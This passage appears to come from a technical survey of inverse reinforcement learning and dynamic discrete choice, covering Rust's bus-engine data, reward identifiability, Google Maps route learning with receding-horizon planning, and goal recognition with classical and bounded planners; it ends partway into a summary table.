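The Hotz–Miller inversion, which the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993, calculates differences in value from how often each choice is made. If Zurcher replaces 20 percent of the engines at some mileage and keeps 80 percent, then keeping an engine is worth ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 units more than replacing it. This calculation doesn't require a planner or a guess at his costs.

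The gap in value between keeping and replacing an engine combines present and future costs. In Rust's model of the 1975 buses, the chance of replacement at 450,000 miles is about 7 percent a month, so the value of keeping the engine is higher by ln(0.93/0.07), or 2.6 units. Based on immediate costs alone, it would be higher by about 9.9 units, because a replacement costs 10.1 and running the old engine for a month costs only 0.2. The difference of 7.3 units, worth about $5,400, is what a new engine is expected to save later.

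Hotz and Miller separate the two parts by assuming that the agent will keep choosing actions at the observed frequencies. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the learner can then solve a set of linear equations to find the discounted features and average shocks that follow each action. It does this once, before trying any weights, and then fits the weights much as it would in a model of one-off choices. The method needs a model of how mileage grows, but it doesn't need to find an optimal policy.

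The frequencies have to be accurate, but Rust had very few readings above 300,000 miles. If a mileage bracket contains one bus and Zurcher replaced its engine, the observed frequency is 100 percent and the implied value gap is infinite. The nested fixed point method works better with sparse data because a few cost parameters determine the probabilities at every mileage.

Rawat and Rust describe a compromise by Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira. It fits the costs from the raw frequencies, uses the fitted model to compute smoother frequencies, and repeats. If this process converges, it gives the same answer as running the nested loops on the choice data. They also report that a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray avoids the inner loop and speeds up estimation by up to a thousand times.

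### Rewards that explain the same choices

Suppose now that the planner is exactly right and the record is endless, so that the learner knows every choice probability. This still doesn't determine the reward. With discounting, and with s′ for the next state, the soft Bellman equations rearrange to

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a]

Cao and colleagues prove that for any function V that assigns a number to each state, this formula gives a reward under which π is the agent's policy and V is its value function. With 90 mileage brackets and two actions, there are 180 rewards to find, but the choices provide only 90 independent probabilities. This leaves 90 numbers free, one value of V for each bracket.

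A smaller depot, where each engine is either fresh or worn, illustrates this freedom. An engine is worn next month if the manager keeps it and fresh if he replaces it. He replaces 20 percent of worn engines and 1 percent of fresh ones, and his discount factor is 0.9. Under reward A, V is 0 in both states. Under reward B, V is 10 for a fresh engine and 0 for a worn one.

| Engine and action | Reward A | Reward B |
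|---|---|---|
| Worn, keep | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Worn, replace | −1.61 | −10.61 |
| Fresh, keep | −0.01 | 9.99 |
| Fresh, replace | −4.61 | −3.61 |

Under reward A, replacing a worn engine carries a small penalty, and a fresh engine has no advantage. Under reward B, replacement carries a large penalty, but a fresh engine has an advantage worth 9 units after discounting. Both rewards lead to the same 20 percent probability of replacement.

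Reward A is the logarithm of the choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial estimate always fits perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a reward is correct.

Rust encountered the problem in his own data. His models of a far-sighted and a short-sighted Zurcher fitted the data differently only because he had assumed a simple shape for the running costs. When he allowed a separate cost for each mileage bracket, the two models had exactly the same fit. His evidence that Zurcher looked ahead therefore depends on assumptions about costs.

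Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust give the example of Lee, Sudhir and Wang's 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction. A reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, so the researchers set the reward for leaving to zero and measured the appeal of each chapter against that. If such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong even though the model fits just as well.

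### What a second environment adds

Observing the same agent in a different environment can also distinguish the two rewards. Suppose the small depot changes its supplier, and rebuilt engines now arrive already worn. Replacing an engine no longer improves future rewards, so the choice depends only on immediate ones. With reward A, the manager still replaces 20 percent of worn engines. With reward B, replacing an engine is 10.39 units worse than keeping it, so he does it about once in 32,000 months.

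If he does almost stop replacing worn engines, the learner can infer how much he valued a fresh one. The gap between keeping and replacing a worn engine was 1.39 when replacement brought a fresh engine, and it is 10.39 when it doesn't. The prospect of a fresh engine was therefore worth 9 units, or 10 before discounting. Putting that value into the formula gives reward B, up to a constant added to every entry.

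Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the two environments are different enough. The two policies give two formulas for the same reward, each with its own unknown value function. Any remaining ambiguity consists of a change h₁ to the first value function and a change h₂ to the second that alter the reward identically:

h₁(s) − γ₁E₁[h₁(s′) | s, a] = h₂(s) − γ₂E₂[h₂(s′) | s, a]

for every state and action. The subscripts mark the discount factor and transition probabilities of each environment. If only constant functions satisfy this, behaviour fixes the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in this way.

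The environments can also be the same if the discount factors differ. At the small depot, records from a patient manager and an impatient one with the same rewards would be enough. The patient manager gives more weight to having a fresh engine next month, and the difference between their choices shows how much that engine is worth.

Two environments can differ greatly and still fail the test. Suppose every engine in one depot will be worn next month and every engine in another will be fresh, whatever the manager does. His choices then show how he compares keeping an engine with replacing it, but not how much he likes having a fresh one, because his actions don't affect whether he gets one.

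*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies when a single environment is enough to identify the reward. It assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome and that the agent has a fixed number of steps. The step limit helps because the agent has less of the future to consider as it nears the end, so one record contains choices made with many different numbers of steps left.

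If the agent always starts in the same state, its behaviour determines the total reward of every path up to a constant, because the path model is exponential in total reward. Whether these totals also determine the reward of each step depends on which paths are possible. They don't if, for example, a bus must alternate between a north and a south depot. Adding 1 to every reward in the north and subtracting 1 from every reward in the south then changes the totals of all paths of the same length by the same amount, so the bus's behaviour can't reveal the change.

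In Rawat and Rust's summary, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues set two conditions for a full answer. After some number of steps, the agent could be in any state and taking any action, and the lengths of the possible loops must have no common divisor greater than 1. The alternating bus fails the second condition because all its loops have even length.

### Which predictions survive the ambiguity

A learner that can't identify the reward can still predict some things correctly. Suppose the small depot has its original supplier and the price of an engine rises by one unit. The learner subtracts 1 from the reward for replacing. Rewards A and B still differ by the same terms in V as before, so they still lead to the same policy as each other. The learner therefore predicts the response to the price correctly whichever reward is true, provided that it has the right discount factor and knows how large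 one unit is compared with the shocks.

The discount factor greatly affects predictions at prices outside the data. Rust plotted how many engines Zurcher would replace at different prices, using a far-sighted and a short-sighted model. The two agreed at the actual price of parts, $4,343, where all the data lay. At other prices they diverged, because the short-sighted model predicted a much stronger response to price.

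A change in the transition probabilities is more dangerous, as in the case of the new supplier. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its rewards from city traffic and then fails on country roads because the inferred rewards include facts about how city traffic moves.

That failure comes from writing the reward as a function of the state and action only. Reward B subtracts 9 extra units for replacing a worn engine because a fresh engine used to follow, and it still subtracts them when none does. If the extra amount depended on the actual next state, it would disappear when no fresh engine followed, and A and B would lead to the same choices under any supplier. Cao and colleagues trace this kind of harmless change to work by Ng and others in 1999, who called it reward shaping. It also limits the result about two environments, because if the true reward may depend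 on the next state, no number of suppliers will identify it, though the unidentified part has no effect on behaviour.

Predicting behaviour in a new environment doesn't always require fully identifying the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers experts who share a reward but act in different environments. Rawat and Rust report its proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee correct predictions elsewhere even when part of the reward remains unknown. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour later found that this guarantee is too weak for finite data, where environments that differ only slightly leave large errors.

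There is some evidence from real experiments. According to Rawat and Rust, the fiction study and a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin each fitted a model to a control group and used it to predict accurately how a treatment group would change its behaviour.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Some researchers describe all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, called the feasible reward set, instead of picking one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators with the same goal. The learner must know a tolerance ε for each demonstrator, which is the most that demonstrator can fall short of the best possible total reward. A reward stays in the set only if, under that reward, every demonstrator's shortfall is within its tolerance.

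A bad demonstrator can help the learner, as the drive home from work shows. A driver who is known to choose optimally takes the ring road (8 miles, two turns) over the side streets (4 miles, six turns), which shows only that a turn is at least as bad as a mile. A second driver with the same tastes takes the side streets. If the two penalties are scaled to add up to 1, the learner knows that her total penalty is at most 1 more than on her best route. The side streets have four fewer miles and four more turns, so the penalty for a turn can exceed the penalty for a mile by at most 0.25. A turn is therefore between 1 and 1.67 times as bad as a mile.

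Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on actions that no earlier one has shown and has a small enough tolerance. For example, suppose rewards are scaled to add up to 1, earlier demonstrators covered 20 state-action pairs, and the new one spends 30 percent of her discounted time on other pairs. The set must then shrink if her tolerance is below 0.3/20, or 0.015. They also show that the set can shrink toward the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to following that policy.

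This method doesn't assume that people make mistakes in the softmax pattern. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues construct cases in which a maximum entropy learner keeps a fixed error while the error of the feasible set becomes arbitrarily small. But the method depends on the stated tolerances. If someone says the second driver loses at most 0.1 when she really loses 1, the learner may rule out the true reward.

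As with the zero reward, the learner can never rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, so it still needs a rule for choosing a useful one from the set of rewards that remain. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues mention work by Lazzati and Metelli that chooses the centre of that set, and they adopt a related idea.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues write the planning problem as linear inequalities in which the reward and the value function are both unknown, and solve for them together. This removes the inner planning loop, but the learner must know all the transition probabilities. With a black-box planner, the learner could only test one candidate reward at a time, by using the planner to find the best achievable total reward and comparing it with the total each demonstrator earned.

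## Route preferences in Google Maps and the choice of planner

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred drivers' route preferences using several planners and the same learning rule. Their road network has about 200 million states, each a road segment, compared with 300,000 in Pittsburgh. They trained on 110 million trips and kept 10 million for validation. Their largest reward model has 360 million parameters.

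The trips came from people using the app's navigation. The average drive was 9.7 km and covered about 100 road segments. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS readings or unusual lengths. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, because no single machine could hold the whole problem.

### One reward for every destination

Each destination creates a different planning problem, since a turn that is right for the airport may be wrong for the beach. A table of turning probabilities therefore needs an entry for every combination of road segment, turn and destination. With 200 million segments, three turns from each, and any segment as a possible destination, the table has 120 quadrillion entries. A turn's reward can stay the same wherever the driver is going, so a table of rewards needs only 600 million entries. The planner handles a new destination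 by ending the trip at a different segment.

A neural network could represent the turning probabilities without storing them in a table, but Google would have to run it at every step of every requested route. Barnes and colleagues instead compute the reward of each road segment once and store it. When a user asks for directions, an ordinary graph search finds the route with the highest reward. Google can use this search whichever planner it used in training.

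### A planner with an adjustable horizon

Replanning after every change to the reward makes training expensive. The shortest-path search in maximum margin planning is fast, while the maximum entropy model's sum over every route is slow. Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), the method that Barnes and colleagues introduced, uses the slow calculation for the next H steps and the fast one for the rest of the trip:

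1. A shortest-path search finds v₀(s), the total reward of the best route from each segment s to the destination.
2. The planner applies the soft Bellman equations H times. Each round computes Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + vₕ₋₁(next state) and then vₕ(s) = ln Σ exp Qₕ(s, a).
3. The last round gives the probability of each turn, which is proportional to exp Q_H(s, a).
4. The modelled driver follows these probabilities for H steps and then takes the best route to the destination.

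The earlier map shows the effect of H. It has three routes from A to B, each worth −2, and routes 1 and 2 share a first road worth −1. With H = 0, the planner picks only one of the three tied routes. With H = 1, it gives each of the two roads out of A a probability of 50 percent, as the action-based model did.

With H = 2, the first round raises the value at the fork from −1 to ln(2 × exp(−1)) = −0.31, because there are two ways to continue. The second round gives the shared road a value of −1.31, compared with −2 for route 3, so the driver takes the shared road two times out of three, which is the maximum entropy answer. Two rounds are enough here because the driver has no choices left after the fork.

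Setting H = 0 gives maximum margin planning if the learner adds the margin to the rewards before the search. H = 1 gives Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and as H goes to infinity, the method becomes the maximum entropy model.

The learning rule is the same for every H. At each segment of a recorded trip, the planner predicts how often the driver will use each road, once before the driver's actual turn and once after it. The learner adds the turn itself to the second prediction, subtracts the first, and multiplies each road's difference by the derivative of that road's reward with respect to the parameters. If the reward comes from a neural network, the learner differentiates through the network but not through the planner.

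When H is zero or infinite, the predictions at successive segments cancel, leaving the recorded trip minus the trip predicted from the origin, as in the taxi model. For finite horizons above 1, the published pseudocode gives a slightly inexact gradient. It uses the last round's probabilities for all H steps, while the exact gradient would use the probabilities from one round earlier at each successive step.

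### When the sum over routes is infinite

As the example of circling two blocks showed, the maximum entropy model fails if the penalty for driving in circles is too small. On a real road network the loops overlap, so checking whether the penalty is large enough takes some linear algebra.

Let M be a matrix with one row and one column for each road segment except the destination. Entry (i, j) is the exponential of the reward for going from segment i to segment j, or zero if a driver can't do so. Multiplying by M extends every path by one step. After many multiplications, each further one changes the total weight of the paths by a factor close to the dominant eigenvalue of M.

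Barnes and colleagues prove that the training loss is finite if this factor is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. (A sentence in their main text mistakenly reverses the two cases.) Above 1, the number of paths grows with length faster than their probability shrinks, and the modelled driver never arrives. Barnes and colleagues saw this in training as sudden jumps in the loss when the rewards approached zero.

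A quick test can show that a set of rewards gives a finite sum over routes. If the exponentiated rewards of the turns from each segment add up to less than 1, the dominant eigenvalue is also below 1 and the sum is finite. With three turns from every segment, a reward below −ln 3 (about −1.10) for each turn is enough. Many networks that fail this test still have a finite sum, for instance because few of their roads form loops.

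The planner also slows down as it approaches the limit. The backward pass is a form of power iteration, a standard method for finding an eigenvector by repeated multiplication, and each round multiplies the error by roughly the dominant eigenvalue of M. If that eigenvalue is 0.9, it takes about 44 rounds to reduce the error a hundredfold. If it is 0.99, it takes about 460.

Transport researchers have the same problem with recursive logit. Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, points out that the search for weights can reach values that make the sum infinite, even if the sum is finite at both the starting weights and the true weights. Researchers often try to prevent this by including only features that people dislike and adding a large penalty for U-turns, but the sum can still be infinite. Oyama instead limits the number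 of moves in a trip, which keeps the sum finite for any weights. With this limit, Oyama could estimate how much street greenery attracts pedestrians in a city centre, while the model without it failed numerically.

RHIP avoids the problem in a similar way. It sums over alternatives for only H steps and then follows a single best route, so the total is always finite when H is finite. The shortest-path search still requires every reward to be zero or negative, and Barnes and colleagues constrain the reward model to ensure this.

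In *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, Tran, Mai and Ha (2025) remove the inner loop. They treat the weights and the value of every state as unknowns in one optimisation problem, and they replace each soft Bellman equation with an inequality. The inequality stops a value from falling below what the equation gives, while maximising the likelihood pushes the values down, so the equations hold at the solution. The resulting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. Tran and colleagues report that their method is about as accurate as the nested method and often about ten times faster on moderate-sized problems. But it needs the planner's equations, so it can't use a black-box planner.

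### Comparing planners and reward models

Because training on the whole world took so much computation, Barnes and colleagues compared the planners in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando. They used four kinds of reward model. The first is linear in the road features, and the second passes the features through a neural network. The third gives every road segment its own parameter, which accounts for nearly all of the 360 million parameters. The fourth adds the neural and per-segment rewards.

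The table gives the percentage of car trips for which the highest-reward route matched the driver's route exactly:

| Planner used in training | Linear | Neural | Per-road | Neural + per-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.44 | 42.41 | 48.53 | 46.82 |
| Bayesian | 45.24 | 46.17 | 49.00 | 49.88 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.21 | 45.44 | 49.22 | 50.07 |
| RHIP | 45.52 | 46.26 | 49.26 | 50.30 |

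With the combined reward, the three planners that give probabilities are within 0.42 percentage points of one another. Switching each of them from the linear reward to the combined one adds 4.6 to 4.9 points, so the reward model made roughly ten times as much difference as the choice among these planners. The gap between the linear version of maximum margin planning and the full version of RHIP is 7.9 points, but more than half of it comes from the reward.

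Using a planner that gives probabilities helped. Maximum margin planning, which does not use one, was about three points behind with most of the reward models, but only half a point behind with the per-road reward alone. Barnes and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the method's poor handling of noisy behaviour.

An exact match doesn't show whether the model gives sensible probabilities to the other routes. Under the maximum entropy planner, the per-road reward matched the right route more often than the linear reward, but its average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 26.7, compared with 4.4 for the linear reward. The combined reward scored 2.9. The three planners barely differed on this measure either, scoring between 2.88 and 2.97 with the combined reward.

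RHIP's lead over the maximum entropy model could be due to chance, with a p-value of 0.051 on 360,000 validation trips. For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, RHIP beat the next-best planner by 0.18 points, with a p-value of 0.122. Barnes and colleagues call both results significant, but they set the threshold at 0.122 instead of the usual 0.05. They note that their test is conservative because it ignores that all the methods predicted the same trips. However, they tried three horizons for RHIP, a setting the other planners don't have, which may have given it a slight advantage. They found that RHIP did not significantly improve how much of each route overlapped with the driver's.

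For the worldwide model, Barnes and colleagues used RHIP with the combined reward and trained it for the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor. It matched 49.58 percent of car trips exactly. The baseline, which used travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.83 percent, and the fastest route matched 38.91 percent. They trained no other planner at this scale, so the worldwide result shows the value of the whole system, not of RHIP in particular.

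### Saving time in training

The stronger argument for RHIP is speed. A horizon of 10 gave the best accuracy, and training was 70 percent faster than with the maximum entropy model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too, considering many options for the next few turns and only a rough route after that. The small accuracy gain is weak evidence for that idea.

The maximum entropy planner became 16 percent faster, with no loss of accuracy, when it started from the shortest-path values. With the usual start, where Z is 0 except at the destination, information spreads outwards by only one segment per round. In the three-route map, the correct value of Z at A is 3 × exp(−2), or 0.41. Starting from the best route alone gives 0.14, which is closer to that value than 0 is.

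Simplifying the map helped more. The researchers merged each segment that had only one exit with the next segment. They also split junctions with unusually many exits so that the computer could store the network in a smaller table. Together these changes made training 2.7 times as fast and hardly affected accuracy.

Arnoldi iteration, a common method for finding eigenvectors, was accurate near the destination but not far from it. If the best route costs 50, Z is about 2 × 10⁻²², and the probability of a turn depends on the ratio between numbers of this size. An error too small to matter near the destination can therefore ruin the probabilities far away. Some estimates were also negative, so they had no logarithm. Power iteration avoids these problems because it can work with logarithms throughout. For the forward pass, solving the equations directly was faster on maps of up to about 10,000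 segments, but not on larger ones.

Barnes and colleagues also rejected learning to choose among the five or so routes that Google Maps already suggests, because the driver's actual route is often not among them. In *Naturalistic Routing Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hartert, Barnes and Abueg (2021) described an earlier design that used a small set of candidates but kept replacing them. A routing engine proposes routes, the learner adjusts the costs to favour the ones closest to what people did, and the engine proposes new routes with the adjusted costs. They explain that new candidates are needed because a learner can't infer whether people avoid tolls if none of its candidates include a toll road.

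### What the rewards contain

Some of the learned rewards correct errors in the map. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, describes a gated road in Nottingham. The map marked the road as private, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour, although the gate is almost never closed. Many drivers used the road anyway, so the learner greatly increased the road's reward.

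The learner made that adjustment because the planner had a wrong description of the road and the learner could fix its predictions only by changing the reward, so the adjustment doesn't mean that drivers like gates. If someone later corrected the map but kept the adjustment, the road would probably look too attractive. Per-road parameters also can't transfer to another city, because each belongs to one segment. The other reward models may not transfer well either, since models trained in one region did worse in others.

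*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* objects that a platform selected the observed routes, so they may not reveal the population's preferences. A driver may follow the app's directions only because she trusts the app, but the learner would count her trip as evidence that she prefers that route.

Barnes reports that the reward model improved routes for users in live experiments, but gives no figures. Google researchers later raised the costs of congested road segments to reduce congestion for everyone, including people who don't use the app, whereas inverse reinforcement learning would have set the costs to match the routes that drivers already took. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten American cities in which Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 such segments per city, alternating between the new and the usual routing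 from day to day. The change affected fewer than 2 percent of trips, and the median speed on the targeted segments rose by about 2 percent.

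## Recognising goals with ordinary planners

Maximum margin planning doesn't produce probabilities, though it can use a planner that returns only the best route. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) found a way to get probabilities from this kind of planner. They study plan recognition, the problem of working out an agent's goal from some of its actions. The observer has a list of possible goals and knows the effects and cost of every action.

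Their black box is a classical planner, a program that searches for a low-cost sequence of actions from a known starting point to a goal, in a world where actions never fail. It returns a plan and its cost, without adding an entropy bonus or summing over alternative plans.

### Two plans for every goal

Ramírez and Geffner call the planner twice for each goal. The first call asks for the cheapest plan that contains all the observed actions in the right order, with any other actions in between. The second asks for the cheapest plan that doesn't contain the full sequence, although it may contain part of it. Let Δ be the second cost minus the first. (The original paper subtracts them the other way round.) Then

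P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where β is the rationality coefficient. The formula follows from giving each of the two plans a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost) and making the two probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose someone is walking through a grid of streets, and the cost of a walk is its length in blocks. The bakery is ten blocks due north, and the library is ten blocks north and three blocks west. The walker's first move is north. The shortest walk to the bakery that starts north is 10 blocks. The shortest one that doesn't is 12, because the walker must step sideways and later come back. So Δ = 2, and with β = 1 the observation has a probability of 0.88. The library is 13 blocks away whether or not the walker starts north, so Δ = 0 and the probability is 0.50.

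Bayes' rule then multiplies each number by the prior probability of the goal. If the two goals were equally likely at first, the bakery has a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50), or 64 percent. If the walker goes to the library three times as often as to the bakery, the bakery's probability is 37 percent.

Ordinary planners have no setting for required or forbidden sequences of actions, so Ramírez and Geffner put the requirement into the description of the world. They add a marker for each observed action, which switches on only if that action happens after the previous marker is on. The two planning problems are then "reach the library with the last marker on" and "reach the library with the last marker off", and any unmodified classical planner can solve them.

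Their earlier method, from 2009, accepted a goal only if the observed actions were part of an optimal plan for it. In one of their examples, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six goals. Its path isn't optimal for any of them, so the earlier method would have rejected all six, whereas the new method ranks them. After six steps, the observed path adds 3.17 to the cost of reaching goal A but only 0.83 to the cost of reaching goal C. With β = 1, the observations have a probability of 4 percent under A and 30 percent under C. By step 11, the method identifies goal E, where the agent ends up.

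### Accuracy on six tasks

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six tasks: stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, carrying keys around a grid, attacking computer servers, delivering packages, moving around a campus, and preparing a meal. The observer saw between 10 and 100 percent of the agent's actions. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among those ranked most likely, for an optimal planner and a greedy one that stops at the first plan it finds.

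| Task | Possible goals | Optimal, 10% seen | Optimal, 50% seen | Greedy, 10% seen | Greedy, 50% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block words | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 |
| Keys on a grid | 7.5 (average) | 75 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Server attacks | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deliveries | 10 | 90 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Campus | 2 | 93 | 100 | 67 | 80 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 88 | 100 | 88 | 100 |

A tie for first place counts as a success, which inflates the method's success rate when few actions have been observed. With 10 percent of the actions in block words, an average of six words tied for first. The simulated agents also followed optimal plans in the first four tasks, so those results don't show how well the method works when agents make mistakes.

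The greedy planner was much faster. With half the actions observed, it took 5 seconds per delivery problem, compared with 813 for the optimal planner. But the plan costs it finds can be wrong, and in block words the errors were large enough to ruin the ranking. A third planner, which kept improving its plans for up to four minutes per problem, almost always matched the optimal one.

### What the cheapest plan leaves out

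The probability of the observations should be the sum of the probabilities of all the plans that contain them. Ramírez and Geffner replace this sum with its largest term, and they acknowledge the drawback. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one contains the observed actions, those actions should have a probability of 25 percent. The formula gives 50 percent because it compares only the lowest-cost plan that contains the actions with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, and the two have the same cost.

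The error can grow as evidence accumulates. Suppose the walker has now gone nine blocks straight north. Avoiding that exact sequence still adds only 2 to the cost of reaching the bakery, since one sidestep is enough, and adds nothing to the cost of reaching the library. The bakery's probability therefore stays at 64 percent, as if the observer had seen only the first block. Raising β doesn't help much, because the observations always have a probability of 50 percent under the library, so the bakery can never be more than twice as likely as the library.

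Counting routes gives a different answer. There are 286 shortest routes to the library, and only four of them begin with nine blocks north. If the walker chooses equally among the shortest routes, as the maximum entropy model predicts when β becomes very large, the observations have a probability of 1.4 percent if the goal is the library and 100 percent if it is the bakery. The probability that the goal is the bakery is then almost 99 percent.

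Replacing each cost in the formula with a soft cost would fix this:

soft cost = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(−β × cost of plan)

The sum covers all plans of one kind, either those with the observed actions or those without them. A maximum entropy planner computes such sums, but a classical planner can handle problems with far too many states to list. Using only the best plan of each kind in place of the sum introduces little error when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and each kind has a single best plan.

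### Sampling rewards instead of listing goals

Some agents are balancing several things, like the driver who dislikes both miles and turns, and no short list of goals describes them. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability for every possible reward function. They use the action-based model, which Ziebart and colleagues criticised for label bias:

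P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ\*(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(αQ\*(s, b, R))

Here α is the rationality coefficient, the sum runs over the available actions b, and Q\* is the total reward from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. The planner is ordinary because randomness enters only when the learner turns values into probabilities.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function given the demonstrations is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the demonstrations. Summing this over all reward functions is infeasible, so Ramachandran and Amir sample reward functions with a random walk. At each step the learner proposes a small change to the reward and computes the ratio of the new reward's probability to the old one's. It always accepts a more probable reward, and it accepts a less probable one with probability equal to the ratio.

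Suppose the driver has taken the ring road once, the penalty per mile is 1, and all penalties per turn are equally likely beforehand. With α = 1, a penalty of 2 per turn gives the ring road a probability of 87 percent, and a penalty of 1.5 gives it 67 percent. A learner at 2 therefore accepts a proposed move to 1.5 77 percent of the time, while a learner at 1.5 always accepts a move to 2. Over many steps, the time spent at each penalty becomes proportional to that penalty's probability given the observed route. The learner needs the planner's values but not their derivatives.

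The walk can take thousands of steps, so Ramachandran and Amir avoid planning from scratch at each one. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, stores the optimal policy for the current reward. If that policy is still optimal after a small change to the reward, PolicyWalk computes its new values by solving linear equations. If it isn't, a few rounds of replanning are usually enough to update it. This shortcut requires access to the policy and the world model. If the planner were fully closed, the learner would have to call it at every step.

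Their derivation mistakenly treats the denominator of the action probabilities as a constant that cancels out of the ratio. In fact it contains Q\*, which changes with the reward. Without the denominator, adding 1 to the reward in every state would make a reward function look more probable, although the agent's behaviour would stay the same. Keeping the denominator takes little extra computation because the planner already supplies the value of every action.

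In random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, the demonstrations came from two simulated agents, one that had stopped learning before its policy was optimal and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the resulting policies lost less reward. To choose a single policy, the learner can average the sampled rewards and plan for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this minimises the expected loss, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward.

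Later methods try to reduce the planning. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look only for the most probable reward. They use gradient ascent, which requires differentiating the values that the planner returns. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searches over possible values instead of possible rewards, because a reward can be computed from values in one step of arithmetic, while computing values from a reward requires a planner.

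### Inferring goals from failed plans

All these methods have trouble with an agent that makes its own goal impossible. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one run, an agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, and unlocks the first door on the way to the blue one. It should have collected two more keys first, so it can no longer reach the blue gem.

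A person watching would probably guess that the agent wanted the blue gem. But in Ramírez and Geffner's formula, no plan for the blue gem contains the observed actions, so they have zero probability under that goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested a related method that compares the cost of each goal's best plan with the cost of continuing from where the agent is now. After the mistake, this method gave all three gems equal probability, while Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning favoured the red gem.

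Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model an agent that doesn't think everything through:

1. The agent draws a random search budget, which limits how many states it can examine. In the main experiments the average was 38.
2. It runs a randomised version of A\*, which usually explores the states that seem to lie on a cheap route to the goal. When the budget runs out, it has a partial plan that ends somewhere promising.
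3. It carries out this plan, and plans again when it reaches the end or something unexpected happens.

An agent like this could easily waste its key on the way to the blue gem, because the space behind the first door is closer to the gem. The mistake is therefore evidence that the blue gem is the agent's goal.

The learner tracks the agent with a particle filter, a large collection of guesses that it reweights as evidence arrives. Each guess consists of a goal and a partial plan. Suppose there are 30 guesses for each gem, and the agent unlocks the door. If 20 blue guesses, two yellow ones and no red ones predicted this, the probability that the blue gem is the goal is 20/22, or 91 percent. The learner calls the planner only when a guessed plan runs out, so it doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every gem in advance.

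To compare the method with human judgement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed volunteers ten runs through the maze, six of them inefficient or failed, and asked at regular intervals which gem the agent wanted. The method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human answers, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This was a small pilot study, with eight volunteers according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

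The method's advantage in accuracy is less clear. The table gives the percentage of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the run. "With advance access" means that the planner concentrated on states in the test runs, which would not be known in practice.

| Task | Limited search | Bayesian | Bayesian, with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67 | 92 | 86 |
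| Doors, keys and gems | 74 | 33 | 80 |
| Block words | 91 | 56 | 96 |
| Server attacks | 87 | 5 | 100 |

The ordinary Bayesian version did badly mainly because its planner couldn't solve the larger problems in the time allowed. With good values, it was more accurate than the limited-search model on all four tasks. The method based on plan costs was better still. At the same stage, it was right every time except on the inefficient runs through the gem maze, where it was right 83 percent of the time. But it needed up to 30 times as much computation per step, and most of the tasks didn't allow irreversible mistakes.

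The inefficient runs came from the same model of limited search that was built into the learner, which should have raised its accuracy. On plans made by five volunteers, the learner was right 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent in block words. People may make more systematic mistakes than stopping a search too early.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say their method works with any planner that can produce partial plans. But to recognise badly failed plans, their learner also has to revise old guesses by replanning from about the point where a guess went wrong. Accepting or rejecting such a revision correctly requires probabilities for the planner's random choices, so the planner isn't fully a black box in this case. They get these probabilities by writing the agent model in Gen, a programming system that tracks random choices.

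### What each planner must return

| Method | What the planner returns | When the learner needs it |
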